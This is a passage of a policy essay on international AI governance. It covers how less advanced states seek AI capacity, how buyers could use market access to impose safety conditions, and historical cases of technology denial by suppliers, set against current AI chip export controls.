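Governments of less advanced states have mostly asked for the means to build and adapt AI themselves. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on capacity building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It calls for help with infrastructure and skills, and for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries.

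More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of the February 2026 summit in India. They took note of a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. The declaration treats safety mainly as a matter of shared tools and good practice. It contains no binding limits and no promise by any supplier to deliver a set amount of computing power, so the United States and China could endorse it while committing to little.

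The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. In the 2025 resolution that set it up, governments put capacity building, the AI gap between countries, and open models and data on the agenda alongside safe and trustworthy AI. Under the resolution, the chairs write a summary that binds no one. Ten days after the Geneva meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

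These states have some concern about the dangers of AI. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the September call for control of frontier AI models, two months after their countries helped found WAICO. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both that call and the San Francisco Declaration. These governments apparently see no contradiction in wanting both more technology and more oversight of the companies that make it. An offer of both might suit them better than a demand to choose between Washington and Beijing.

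Less advanced states could also set the safety conditions themselves. Under Aguirre's proposal, described earlier, every country would close its market to AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. Mid-sized states have the most to gain from this, since they have customers the companies want and few developers of their own to protect. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest. They suggest India could demand access on its own terms, including the means to develop frontier systems locally.

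The European Union already uses access to its market in a similar way. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. The law applies to American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. It does not stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere or using it internally, and market access gives buyers no leverage over a developer willing to do without their business.

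A supplier that attaches safety conditions to its AI can lose customers to a rival that drops them. If a large group of buyers sets the conditions instead, suppliers can win those customers by meeting them. The group has to be large because a company would rather leave one small market than change how it builds its models. Its members also have to refuse separate deals. India, for example, might be tempted to relax the rules for a supplier that promised it chips.

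### Denial and home-grown programmes

A supplier worried about misuse could refuse to provide a state with advanced technology. But the state might then build its own, and outsiders would have no inspectors on site and no supplies to withhold.

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a powerful American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States feared that India would use it for nuclear weapons research and agreed to sell only a less powerful model. In response, the Indian government founded a national centre for advanced computing in 1988, which completed one of India's first supercomputers, the PARAM 8000, three years later. It linked many small processors imported from a British company. India got around the American refusal quickly, but only because another supplier sold it the main component.

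Rocket engines took much longer to develop. In the early 1990s the United States pressed Russia to cancel its transfer to India of the technology for cryogenic engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel and can lift heavy satellites. Russia sold India finished engines but withheld the know-how. India developed its own and flew one successfully in January 2014, some twenty years later. A supplier that wanted only delay would consider this a success, but the refusal to share the technology also left India with a complete domestic version and a lasting grievance.

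Advanced AI chips are probably closer to the rocket engines, since nobody can assemble them from parts on the open market. China still cannot make enough of them, but it is making progress. At the July conference in Shanghai, Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 chips designed to work without American semiconductors, aicentral reports. American export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy such hardware, although Beijing started trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips years before the controls.

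For now, Chinese developers need most of what Huawei produces, but if Huawei can eventually export large numbers of these clusters, a refusal by Washington will matter much less. In November the United States introduced new chip licences for five countries, three of which (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) had joined WAICO in July. The licences make a Chinese alternative more attractive, though they cannot have caused those three countries to join.

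Only a state with capital or engineers can realistically respond to denial by building a national programme. Refusing chips to a low-income state would probably push it towards whichever hosted service it could afford. If refused chips, India or the United Arab Emirates could start a programme that no supplier controls, or deepen a partnership with China. The Emirati nuclear pledge offers one way to avoid this. The United Arab Emirates gave up the sensitive technology while it could buy what it needed from several countries at once under long-term contracts. In AI, that would mean offering such a state dependable computing power from more than one supplier while refusing it the most dangerous transfers. The suppliers would have to agree not to drop the safety conditions to win its business.
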